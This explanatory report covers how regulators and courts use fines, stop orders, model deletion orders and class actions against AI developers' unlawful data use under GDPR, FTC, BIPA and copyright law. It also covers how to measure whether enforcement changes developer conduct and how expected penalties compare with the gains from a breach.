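# How fines, lawsuits, collective actions and injunctions change the way AI developers handle data

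## How AI developers mishandle data, and who can act against them

AI developers train models on very large collections of text, images, sound and other records. Many of those records describe identifiable people, and many contain work that authors and publishers own. Privacy, consumer-protection and copyright law limit how a company may obtain and use this material. When a developer breaks these laws, a regulator can fine it or order it to stop, a court can award damages, and in some cases an authority can make the developer destroy the model.

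The European Union's central statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018. Each member state enforces it through a public data protection authority. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so regulators and plaintiffs rely on a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, state laws such as Illinois' statute on biometric data, and copyright.

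*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. The Commission supervises many of the largest US technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. "Data conduct" covers everything a developer does with data, including collecting it, training on it, keeping it, sharing it, and telling people about it. A "breach" here means a failure to meet a legal duty, whether or not anyone hacked or leaked anything.

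### Where breaches occur in a model's life

Most training data starts with web scraping, in which software copies pages automatically. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines separate targeted scraping, which follows set criteria, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds. A developer that crawls without criteria may not know whose data it holds. The typical breach is to take personal data without a lawful ground and without telling anyone. Clearview AI, a US company, built a face-search engine this way, from photographs on social media and other sites.

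Buying a dataset does not free a developer from responsibility for how it uses the data. In the EDPB's view, whoever scrapes the data and the developer that later trains on it are each responsible, in principle, for their own processing.

When developers mishandle data in training, they usually put it to a new use without a legal basis. Italy's data protection authority found in 2024 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and fined it €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the decision and the fine in March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

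Once a product is running, its users supply more data. An AI agent connected to someone's email account can read all their messages, including those sent by other people. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents and similar tools drew from private messages. The Commission told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

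Developers also often keep data for longer than users expect or without saying for how long. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a mild example. When the marketplace Etsy was preparing a customer-support chatbot in 2025, the regulator objected to how the company communicated its retention periods, and Etsy then added the period for chat transcripts to its privacy policy.

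Some companies mishandle data by sharing it with a company that their users have never heard of. In March 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid over an allegation that it had shared user data in this way. Inside Privacy's *FTC alleges OkCupid data sharing amounted to a deceptive practice* names the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. The transfer included nearly three million user photos, and OkCupid set no contractual limits on their use, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Enforcement Alert* (2026).

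Companies sometimes keep data they promised to delete. The FTC alleged in 2021 that the photo app Everalbum told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but kept the photos.

### The main legal duties

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases before it does anything with personal data. Consent is the best known, but it rarely fits scraping because the developer has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Posting something in public does not amount to consent. The EDPB does not treat the absence of a robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, as consent either.

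Developers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests". To use this legal ground, a developer must meet three conditions. It must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. It must need the personal data for that purpose, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. And the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh the developer's interest. This last condition, the balancing test, depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

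In the EDPB's worked examples, a company fails if it gathers online voice recordings to sell a voice generator and takes no steps to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. A text model developer will generally pass if it uses only freely accessible material that people plainly made public, leaves out copyrighted content, limits memorisation, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. Few large training sets meet all these conditions, so most real disputes fall between the two examples.

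The rule may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would add an article on AI to the GDPR. According to EAIF's position paper (2026), the article would confirm that AI development can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, subject to the balancing test, extra safeguards and a right to object. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) still treated the package as a proposal in November 2026.

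The GDPR's transparency duty requires a company to tell people that it is using their data, why, and where it got the data. A company that scrapes data doesn't have to notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. According to the EDPB, a public notice is enough for a huge collection of forum posts going back twenty years, but a developer that holds the names and email addresses of a closed group of 5,000 people should message each of them.

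People can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests to use their data, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. They can also ask to access, correct or erase their data, and a company must generally answer a request within one month, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) sets out. An objection that arrives after training comes too late to keep the data out of the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) suggests that developers leave a gap between collecting data and using it, so that people can act in time.

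In US federal law, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the benefits do not outweigh that injury. In privacy cases, the FTC has relied heavily on deception claims, comparing a company's privacy policy with what the company did. These claims are harder to bring against a developer that promised little than against one that broke a privacy promise.

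Illinois' 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) imposes duties on private companies regardless of what they have promised. They must give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, publish a retention schedule, and destroy the data on time. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any loss. For AI developers, the legal risk is mostly in face and voice recognition, where training can involve extracting such measurements from photos or recordings.

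Copyright protects authors, not the people a text describes. It applies to training data because a developer has to copy a work to train on it. In the United States, a developer can plead fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. How the developer got the work is a separate issue. If one company buys and scans a book and another downloads it from a pirate library, their models may be identical, but the second company has an unlicensed copy to defend even before training begins. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out, and it gives scientific research more freedom.

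### Why a trained model makes a breach hard to undo

Erasing a person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters and whatever the model retains about that person is spread across them. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed what happens when somebody asks a company to correct or erase personal data in a model, and found difficulties at every step.

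The company must first find out what the model has retained. Its training records cannot show this, because a model memorises only some of the data it is trained on. The most mature test plants random "canary" records in the training data and later checks whether the model reveals them, so only a company that controls the training can run it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that a company generally cannot identify a particular person within its model. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this position could let companies escape requests altogether.

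Removal is harder still, since the surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. For the largest models that is often prohibitively expensive, and the original training pipeline or a detailed record of the data may no longer exist, as *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out. Some scholars argue that the GDPR's right to erasure lets a person demand full retraining, while the CNIL holds that a company may in principle refuse because of the cost.

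Machine unlearning techniques try to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than a full retrain. The approximate versions may leave traces of the data, and no standard test exists to show that they worked. The model's performance can fall sharply as a developer removes more data. An attacker who can query the model before and after unlearning may recover the records that the developer tried to remove. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes formal guarantees for large networks as elusive. Filters on a model's output can hide personal data from users, but the data stays in the parameters.

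Other companies adapt a released model, combine it with others and pass the results on, usually knowing only their immediate supplier or customer. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting models "models in the dark". When a developer cleans its own model, the versions that others already have do not change.

The EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running an unlawfully trained model if the developer can show that the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant. An authority can still punish the original training, but the developer may keep the model.

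### The instruments

A fine is money that a public body makes a company pay to the state as punishment. The most serious GDPR breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The FTC has a more limited power to fine, because it can generally seek a civil penalty only when a company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

A stop order is a binding order to halt a use of data. Some regulators can issue one themselves, and so can courts, whose stop orders are called injunctions. In urgent cases the Irish regulator can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. Kelly and O'Shea note that the regulator first used this power against X, over the training of the chatbot Grok.

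A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a developer to destroy models that it built from unlawfully obtained data. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* uses "disgorgement" only for removing the data's effects while keeping the model, but adds that this is often impossible, so an order to do it can amount to destroying the model. The FTC has obtained model deletion orders under Section 5, including one against Everalbum. In Europe, the EDPB's opinion allows an authority to order the erasure of part of a dataset, then of the whole dataset or the model itself, if the authority judges that proportionate.

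In a damages suit, the people affected ask a court for money and usually must prove a loss. Statutory damages remove that burden by setting a sum per person or per work, as BIPA does and as US copyright law does for works registered in time. A US class action lets a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, so modest individual sums add up to a large total.

The main form of collective redress in Europe is the representative action, in which an organisation approved by a member state, typically a consumer association, sues on behalf of consumers under a 2020 EU directive. The organisation can seek an order to stop the practice, compensation, or both. Depending on national law, consumers either have to opt in or are included unless they opt out.

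| Instrument | Who brings it | Who decides | What it can demand | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | EU: data protection authority. US: FTC or state attorney general | EU: usually the authority, with appeal to a court. US: a court, often by approving a settlement | Payment as punishment | The state |
| Stop order | Regulator, private claimant or approved organisation | Regulator or court, depending on the country | An end to a particular use of data, temporary or permanent | Nobody |
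| Model deletion order | US: FTC. EU: data protection authority | US: FTC (often by consent) or a court. EU: the authority, with appeal to a court | Destruction of data and of models built from it | Nobody; the developer bears the loss |
| Damages suit, including class actions | Affected people or rights holders | Court, which must also approve a class settlement | Compensation or statutory damages, sometimes an injunction | Claimants, after any lawyers' share |
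| Representative action | Approved organisation | Court | An injunction, compensation or other redress | Consumers, after any deductions that national law allows |

Fines generally do not fund the regulators that impose them. In Ireland, a court must confirm a fine imposed by the Data Protection Commission, and the money then goes to the central exchequer rather than to the Commission.

### The lead-authority rule

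Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, if a company has its main EU establishment in one country, that country's authority leads on its cross-border cases. This avoids a separate investigation in every member state where the company operates. The other authorities can comment on a draft decision and object to it, and the EDPB settles disputes they cannot resolve. In an emergency, another authority may act on its own territory for up to three months.

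In a February 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a company's European headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how to use the data and has the power to carry out those decisions. On this reading, a company with its European headquarters in Dublin that makes those decisions in California has no main establishment and cannot use the one-stop-shop rule. McDonagh, in *European Data Protection Board clarifies the one-stop-shop test*, calls it debatable whether that reading is correct.

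When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it had no EU establishment, so any national authority could act against it. Italy's did, and authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations. In February 2024 the company set up OpenAI Ireland Limited. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* observed that Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had already set up in Ireland. An EDPB taskforce noted that authorities should hand pending cases about continuing infringements to the new lead authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that several of the national investigations may have been absorbed or frozen as a result.

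A US developer whose Irish subsidiary really makes the decisions therefore faces one possible investigator instead of many. European enforcement then depends heavily on that regulator's priorities and capacity. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million for that year. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* mentions criticism that the system is slow and that procedures differ between countries. A new EU regulation with common procedural rules came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New regulation to streamline cross border GDPR enforcement*, but it covers only cases that begin after a later start date.

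The rule binds only data protection authorities. A person seeking compensation under the GDPR can sue in the country where they live, whichever authority leads. An Irish headquarters does not protect a developer from copyright claims or the FTC.

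## How to tell whether enforcement changed a developer's conduct

To find out whether a fine or court order changed how a company handles data, somebody has to measure directly what the company does with it. The company usually announces changes and the regulator usually counts the case as a success, but neither is good evidence that the company's conduct changed. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed nearly thirty years of empirical research on EU data protection law. They criticise public evaluations for relying on counts of cases and fines and on surveys of public awareness. The European Commission used both when it claimed that the GDPR was an overall success after two years. Such counts measure how active regulators are, and the surveys measure what people know or believe, so neither shows what companies do with data.

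### The procedure

1. Name the conduct. Describe the breach as a specific act, such as "trained on private messages without a legal basis". Nobody can measure "poor privacy practices".
2. Find an observable measure. Outsiders should be able to count it repeatedly in the same way, and it should move if the conduct changes.
3. Fix a baseline. Measure for several months before the company had reason to expect a sanction, because companies often start adjusting early.
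4. Find a comparison group. Look for companies in the same market, using the same technology, that did not face the sanction.
5. Watch for relapse. Keep measuring for a year or more, since some companies return to the old practice once attention has moved on.

The answer also depends on whether the change affects how the developer handles data. When the Irish regulator objected to Etsy's retention notice, Etsy changed a document. A developer that adds a switch to keep a user's chats out of training has changed a product setting, but this affects training only if the training pipeline (the steps that collect data, filter it and feed it to the model) leaves those chats out. A sanction can also change what other companies do. Lawyers call this general deterrence, and they call the effect on the sanctioned company specific deterrence.

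| Depth | Typical change | Where to look | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A clearer privacy policy | Dated copies of the policy | Everything the company does with data |
| Product settings | An opt-out, or training switched off by default | Test accounts in several countries | Data the company already holds |
| Training pipeline | The developer drops a dataset or filters out some users' data | Data inventories, filtering code and training logs, usually visible only to the developer or to an authority that demands them | Models already released |
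| Other companies | Rivals abandon the same practice | The same measures, applied to companies that nobody sanctioned | Practices that the decision did not mention |

### A worked example: trackers on websites

A tracker is code on a web page that collects data about visitors, often across many sites. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) asked whether the GDPR led publishers to use fewer trackers. "Publisher" here means anyone who runs a website, including shops and search engines.

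Their counts come from WhoTracks.me, which gathers data from people who use privacy tools such as the Ghostery browser extension. The sample covers 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, which includes 12 months before the GDPR and 20 after. The researchers put 67 publishers in the EU group because they had an EU web domain, such as .de, or drew more visitors from the EU than from elsewhere. The other 227 formed the comparison group.

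| Average trackers per publisher | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU publishers | 16.6 | 22.8 | +6.2 |
| Other publishers | 9.3 | 19.4 | +10.1 |

Tracking by EU publishers rose by 37%, but that increase alone doesn't show that the law failed. Comparing the two groups only after the law took effect would also mislead, because EU publishers had started from a much higher level and still used more trackers than the others.

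A difference-in-differences design avoids both mistakes. It measures the change within each group, which removes the difference in starting levels, and then subtracts the comparison group's change from the EU group's, which removes the effect of whatever was increasing tracking everywhere. The design assumes that without the GDPR, EU publishers would also have added 10.1 trackers and reached 26.7. They reached 22.8, so the estimated effect is a reduction of about 3.9 trackers per publisher, or 14.8%, even though tracking grew.

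The calculation holds only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Miller and colleagues tested this by pretending that the GDPR had started in each of the eleven months before it did. In ten of those months they found no significant effect, as expected if the trends were parallel. However, they had also removed 60 publishers from the comparison group by hand because their earlier trends looked unusual, which makes the test easier to pass. When they put those publishers back and used a second method, in which an algorithm builds the comparison group, they found a reduction of 5.3 trackers.

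The effect was in the same direction in the study's main checks, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.1 trackers. Assuming that both groups would have grown by the same percentage, instead of the same number of trackers, gives a reduction of 39%. In a much larger sample of 29,735 publishers, the reduction was only about one tracker per site.

The type of tracker matters too. Publishers cut trackers that collect and share personal data by about 2.2 per site, in line with the law's purpose, but the number of advertising trackers did not fall significantly. Publishers also cut some trackers that websites need to function, such as those that deliver content, and counting all trackers together would make those cuts look like progress.

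An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on the Amount* (Lukic, Miller and Skiera, 2021), estimated a reduction of about 9%, but it had only one month of data from before the law, April 2018. The later version found that EU publishers had already cut trackers that month, apparently in anticipation of the law, so using April as the baseline would understate the law's effect. The baseline can explain only part of the gap between the two estimates, because the versions also use different samples and comparison groups.

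Researchers disagree about the timing. Three earlier studies listed by Lukic and colleagues found that tracking fell at first and later rose. In *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) followed 909 news and media sites and also found that tracking fell in both the EU and the US, then rose again on EU sites several months later. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, estimated the effect month by month and found no significant effect until August 2018, after which it grew for eight months.

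Different measuring tools may explain some of this disagreement. The three earlier studies used crawlers, which are programs that visit sites automatically. A crawler that never clicks "accept" can miss trackers that load only after consent. WhoTracks.me records what real visitors encounter, including behind consent banners and log-ins. The length of a study also matters, because a short one would miss a slow effect or a relapse. In 2018 the companies behind WhoTracks.me compared just one month before the GDPR with one month after, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google the main beneficiary of GDPR, ad tracking study finds* (2018).

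### What happened after the Google fine

The tracker study measures the effect of a new law and its threat of fines, not the effect of any particular enforcement action. The €50 million fine that France's CNIL imposed on Google in January 2019 is the obvious case to examine more closely. According to Digiday's *‘The industry can’t say it hasn’t been warned’*, the CNIL mainly objected that Google had combined several purposes when it asked users to agree to targeted advertising. Executives at other digital media companies wondered whether they would be next.

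Miller (2025), in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*, reports that the number of trackers fell after the fine and then rebounded. The article presents this as evidence that fines work but gives no figures. The tracker study's monthly estimates allow a rough check. They compare the number of trackers EU publishers used with the number they were predicted to use without the GDPR.

| Month | Trackers per EU publisher, compared with the prediction |
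|---|---|
| July 2018 | −1.4 |
| October 2018 | −4.3 |
| December 2018 | −5.6 |
| January 2019 (fine) | −6.7 |
| April 2019 | −8.7 |
| July 2019 | −5.8 |
| December 2019 | −6.4 |

The gap widened from 5.6 trackers in December to 8.7 in April, and by July it was almost back to where it had been before the fine. This seems to fit Miller's account, but the figures don't show that the fine had an extra effect, because the gap was already widening at about the same rate, roughly 0.8 trackers a month, in the second half of 2018.

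The rebound is also ambiguous. Tracking on EU sites stayed roughly level in this period, while the predicted number of trackers stopped rising in April 2019. The gap could therefore shrink without EU publishers adding many trackers.

Another problem is that WhoTracks.me cut the number of publishers it covered from 14,194 in December 2018 to 3,015 in January 2019, the month of the fine. Tracker counts then jumped in both groups, and Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the two changes were connected. The measure is also a poor match for the breach, because the study counts trackers on other companies' websites, whereas the CNIL objected to how Google asked its own users for consent. A fall in those trackers could suggest general deterrence, but it would not show whether Google had changed its consent process.

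Changes in web traffic are also hard to attribute to a single fine. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, studied 6,387 websites and estimated that the GDPR had reduced weekly visits by 4.9% after three months and by 10.0% after eighteen. The Google fine came during the fifteen months in which visits fell by the further 5.1 percentage points, but so did other enforcement actions and more publicity about data collection, and websites were also finding it harder to attract visitors through targeted advertising. The researchers consider publicity and weaker advertising the more likely long-term causes. Visits also measure what users do, so even a clear drop after the fine would be weak evidence of a change in how companies handled data.

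Researchers cannot separate the effect of a single sanction from the effects of everything else that happened around the same time. Several sanctions on different dates would be more informative. If tracking fell after each one, and fell most among companies in the same country and line of business as the sanctioned company, coincidence would be a weak explanation.

### Why AI training is harder to observe

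Web trackers load in the visitor's browser, so anyone with the right extension can count them every month on thousands of sites. Outsiders can't observe AI training this way, because it takes place on computers the developer owns or rents. They can question the finished model, but models memorise only part of their training data, so failing to extract a person's data doesn't prove that the developer left it out.

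Comparison groups are harder to find too. A developer can give EU users a different privacy setting, but it often trains one model for all its markets, so there is no version unaffected by the enforcement to compare it with. There are also only a dozen or so large developers, rather than 294 publishers, so one company's change of strategy can shift the average. Timing is also a problem, because a change to the pipeline may not affect the public until the next model comes out, and by then much else about the product has changed.

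Researchers often have to work from documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 documents from six chatbot developers, including privacy policies and help pages, and concluded that all six companies train on users' chats, although some of the policies say only that they "may". Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy limited training on chats to users who had explicitly opted in. Dated policies can show when a company changed its stated rules, but not whether its pipeline leaves out the chats of people who refused.

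The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can use to build products) on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twenty of the questions in the December 2025 edition concern how developers obtain, process and describe their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

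The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in conduct. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised the questions, added companies and set stricter criteria for several items. Every company in the index submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the thirteen. Following one item at one company is safer. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training. In 2025 it did not, even though its total score remained among the highest.

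The index measures disclosure, so it is most useful when the breach was a failure to tell people something. A developer could get a perfect score and still have obtained its data unlawfully.

### Have lawsuits made developers disclose less?

Fear of litigation is one plausible explanation for developers' secrecy about their training data. A copyright plaintiff has to show that the developer copied particular works, and a published list of sources could supply the evidence. If this explanation is right, enforcing copyright law is making developers worse at meeting legal duties to disclose their training data.

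The index offers only weak support for the claim. Wan and colleagues found developers just as reluctant to discuss computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have as they were to discuss training data. Those other subjects carry little copyright risk, so if lawsuits were the main cause, developers should be more secretive about training data. Commercial secrecy would explain their reluctance on all four subjects.

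The timing doesn't show whether lawsuits made developers less open about their training data. Developers already disclosed little about that data in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023. That month, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quoted one of the index's creators as saying that developers were becoming less transparent. Average scores rose in 2024, while authors were suing several developers, but most of the new disclosures concerned data workers, computing power and usage policies. Developers could have become more open about those subjects while staying quiet about the sources of their data.

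Differences between companies suggest that their scores don't have a single legal cause. IBM and xAI are subject to the same US copyright law, yet their scores are 81 points apart. Wan and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to how much each company cares about transparency. Companies that sell to other businesses scored higher, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation. Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, lost only 5 points that year, while Mistral lost 37. But these are total scores, so a company could have disclosed less about data without lowering its total.

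Fear of lawsuits may well be one reason for the secrecy, but nobody has used this index to show that it is the main one. A proper test would use only the data questions that stayed the same between editions. It would compare each developer's answers before and after its first copyright suit with those of developers that had not yet been sued. Even that test would be fragile, because only six companies appear in all three editions.

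### Signs of cosmetic compliance

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, but each is a reason to ask for evidence from the training pipeline before accepting that a company has changed.

- The company rewrote its privacy policy but can't name a setting, dataset or model that changed along with it.
- The new policy describes what the company "may" do. A company that has ended a practice can simply write that it has ended it.
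- The opt-out covers only future data, and the company doesn't explain what happened to data it had already collected or to models it had already trained.
- The company carries on as before under a new legal label. Lefrere and colleagues suggest that some websites may have done this by claiming a legitimate interest in visitors' data.
- The total falls but the most profitable practice continues, as advertising trackers did after the GDPR.
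- The company made changes only where they cost little. Among the news sites, those that cut tracking most and for longest had few EU visitors to lose.
- The control exists but doesn't work, like the consent banners on some websites that kept tracking people who had refused.
- The company stops publishing information that outsiders had used to check its conduct, and gives no reason.
- The improvement fades within months of the decision.

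## How to compare an expected penalty with the gain from misusing data

A fine deters a developer only if the developer expects it to cost more than the breach will earn. When a company chooses its training data, it doesn't know whether a regulator will ever act, whether a court will uphold the fine, or how many years that will take. The chance of avoiding the fine and the delay before paying it both reduce the expected penalty, so even a very large fine may have had little effect on the company's choice.

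Economists have compared penalties and gains in this way since the 1960s. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to be better off than if they had spent their time and money on something else. In Becker's model, the value of an offence to the offender is:

Expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome in money, can ignore U. The offence is then worth Y − p × f, and the company breaks the law if that is more than it would gain from its best lawful option.

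Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give a related rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If a breach does €10 million of harm and authorities punish one breach in five, the fine should be €50 million. A company that gains more than the harm it causes would still go ahead, and under this rule that is acceptable. Data protection law has no such exception for profitable breaches, so a fine meant to stop them has to outweigh the company's gain, whatever the harm.

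### The formula and a worked case

For a fine on an AI developer, the chance of punishment has several parts, and delay matters too:

Expected penalty = p × s × c × F / (1 + r)^t

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an authority acts and imposes a fine | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that the fine survives appeal | 0.5 |
| c | Share of the surviving fine that the authority collects | 1 |
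| F | Size of the fine | €100 million |
| r | Discount rate, meaning the yearly return the company can earn on the money until it pays | 10% |
| t | Years between the breach and the payment | 5 |

In this hypothetical example, multiplying the first four terms gives €10 million. Dividing that by 1.1 five times, to allow for the delay, leaves an expected penalty of about €6.2 million. If the breach earns €50 million, the gain is about eight times the expected penalty. For the expected penalty to match the gain at the same odds, the fine would have to be about €805 million.

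The next table shows how far each change would help.

| Case | Expected value of a €100 million fine | Fine needed to outweigh a €50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | €6.2 million | €805 million |
| Chance of action rises to 40% | €12.4 million | €403 million |
| Delay falls to one year | €9.1 million | €550 million |
| Authority collects only half | €3.1 million | €1.6 billion |
| 40% chance of action, 80% chance of surviving appeal, one-year delay | €29.1 million | €172 million |

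An authority often can't make up for a low chance of punishment with a bigger fine, because the law caps the amount. Under the GDPR's 4% limit, only a company with worldwide turnover above about €20 billion could receive a fine of €805 million, so no lawful fine would be large enough for a smaller developer in the original example.

Anyone applying the formula to a real developer has to guess most of the terms. Italy's fine on OpenAI was overturned on appeal, but one case is a poor basis for estimating s. Irish fines also need a court's confirmation, which adds to t. Running the calculation with a low and a high value for each term is more honest than picking one figure.

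### Comparing a fine with a halt

Suppose an authority can instead halt the developer's product immediately for 11 months, and the product earns €10 million a month in profit. The halt would cost the company €110 million, about the same as the fine. With the same 20% chance of action, its expected cost in advance is €22 million, more than three times that of the fine. A fine would have to reach about €354 million to match it.

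The difference comes almost entirely from appeal and delay. The chance of a successful appeal halves the fine's value, and the five-year wait then reduces what remains by more than a third. Neither reduces the value of the halt if it takes effect at once and no court suspends it. If there were an even chance that a court would suspend the order on its first day, the halt would be worth €11 million.

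Even the full €22 million would not outweigh a €50 million gain. At a 20% chance of action, the halt would have to last 25 months to offset that gain. The cost of a halt also depends on what users do. If they wait and come back, the company only postpones some of its earnings, but if they move to a rival, it keeps losing money after the halt ends. A halt costs a developer little if the model isn't yet earning anything.

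### How to estimate the gain

The gain is what the developer earned from misusing the data minus what it would have earned from its best lawful alternative. The alternatives are usually to obtain suitable data lawfully, which takes money and time, or to train without the data and accept a weaker model.

Suppose the same product earns €10 million a month. Licensing the data lawfully would have cost the developer €50 million, made up of €20 million in fees and €30 million in profit lost to a three-month launch delay. Training the model without the data would have reduced earnings by €3 million a month for two years, or €72 million in total. The developer would have chosen to license because it was cheaper, so the breach gained it €50 million. Adding the €72 million would count the same advantage twice.

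Each part needs its own evidence:

- **Data costs avoided.** Prices in licensing deals for similar data are the best guide. For scraped personal data there may be no such market, because nobody can license the personal data of millions of strangers. The comparison is then with collecting data from people who agree, or with going without.
- **Time saved.** Internal schedules show how long the developer thought the lawful route would take. An authority with investigative powers can demand them, but outsiders rarely see them.
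- **Model quality.** The developer can train two small models, one with the disputed data and one without, and compare their test scores. Turning a difference in scores into lost customers is much more speculative, and a small model may not show what the data did for a large one.

Sales of personal data offer a rough check on estimates of the gain. In June 2025, 23andMe's co-founder and a nonprofit research institute agreed to pay $305 million for the bankrupt DNA-testing company's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). That price reflects everything the buyers hoped to do with the customers' DNA data, so the gain from using such data in one training run could be far smaller.

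These estimates will often span a wide range, and the required fine varies in proportion. With the odds in the original example, a gain of €20 million to €200 million would require a fine of about €320 million to €3.2 billion.

### Is it better to raise the odds or the fine?

In the formula, doubling the chance of action has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker showed that this holds only for risk-neutral offenders. An offender who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment, and one who dislikes risk responds more to a heavier punishment.

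Raising the chance of enforcement action requires more investigators and court time, whereas raising the fine costs the state almost nothing extra. Becker pointed out that if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to punish very rarely but very heavily.

The studies Becker cited suggested that this would work badly for ordinary crime. They covered seven serious offences in the United States, including robbery, burglary and car theft, and usually found that the probability of conviction affected crime more than the punishment did. But individuals commit these crimes, and a company with lawyers and a compliance budget may respond differently.

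Evidence on companies is less clear. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on deterring corporate crime. Single measures, such as a new law or punitive sanctions alone, had weak or inconsistent effects, while combinations of measures reduced offending more reliably. Its categories don't separate the chance of a sanction from its size, so the review doesn't show which matters more.

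The case for making enforcement against AI developers more likely, rather than making fines larger, is mainly arithmetic. The law and the company's assets both limit the fine, while a chance of enforcement that starts at 20% could rise a lot.

### When a fine works as a price

A fine can also make a breach more common. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

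There are two main explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may not have known how a centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation seems more relevant to AI developers. If the first fine for a new kind of breach were small, the whole industry would learn how little the practice costs.

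It is doubtful how far this finding applies to AI developers. The study involved small sums and a personal relationship between parents and staff, and a large enough fine would presumably have made parents arrive on time. Large companies may also already treat fines as prices. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) describes the GDPR's fines and compensation claims together as a pricing system for legal risk, which companies build into their decisions.

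A company can treat a fine as the price of misusing data only if it can pay and continue the misuse. If the authority also orders it to stop, paying the fine doesn't allow it to continue, but it may still keep whatever it gained before the order, including the trained model.

### What the formula leaves out

A sanctioned company can lose business as well as money. Zhang and Zhu argue that buyers of data rely on the seller's reputation because they often can't check the data's quality before they pay. The loss of business begins when the authority announces its decision, and a successful appeal years later may not reverse it. The size of this loss is unknown. Zhang and Zhu tested their ideas in a simulated Chinese market where hospitals sold data to AI companies, using language models in place of human survey respondents.

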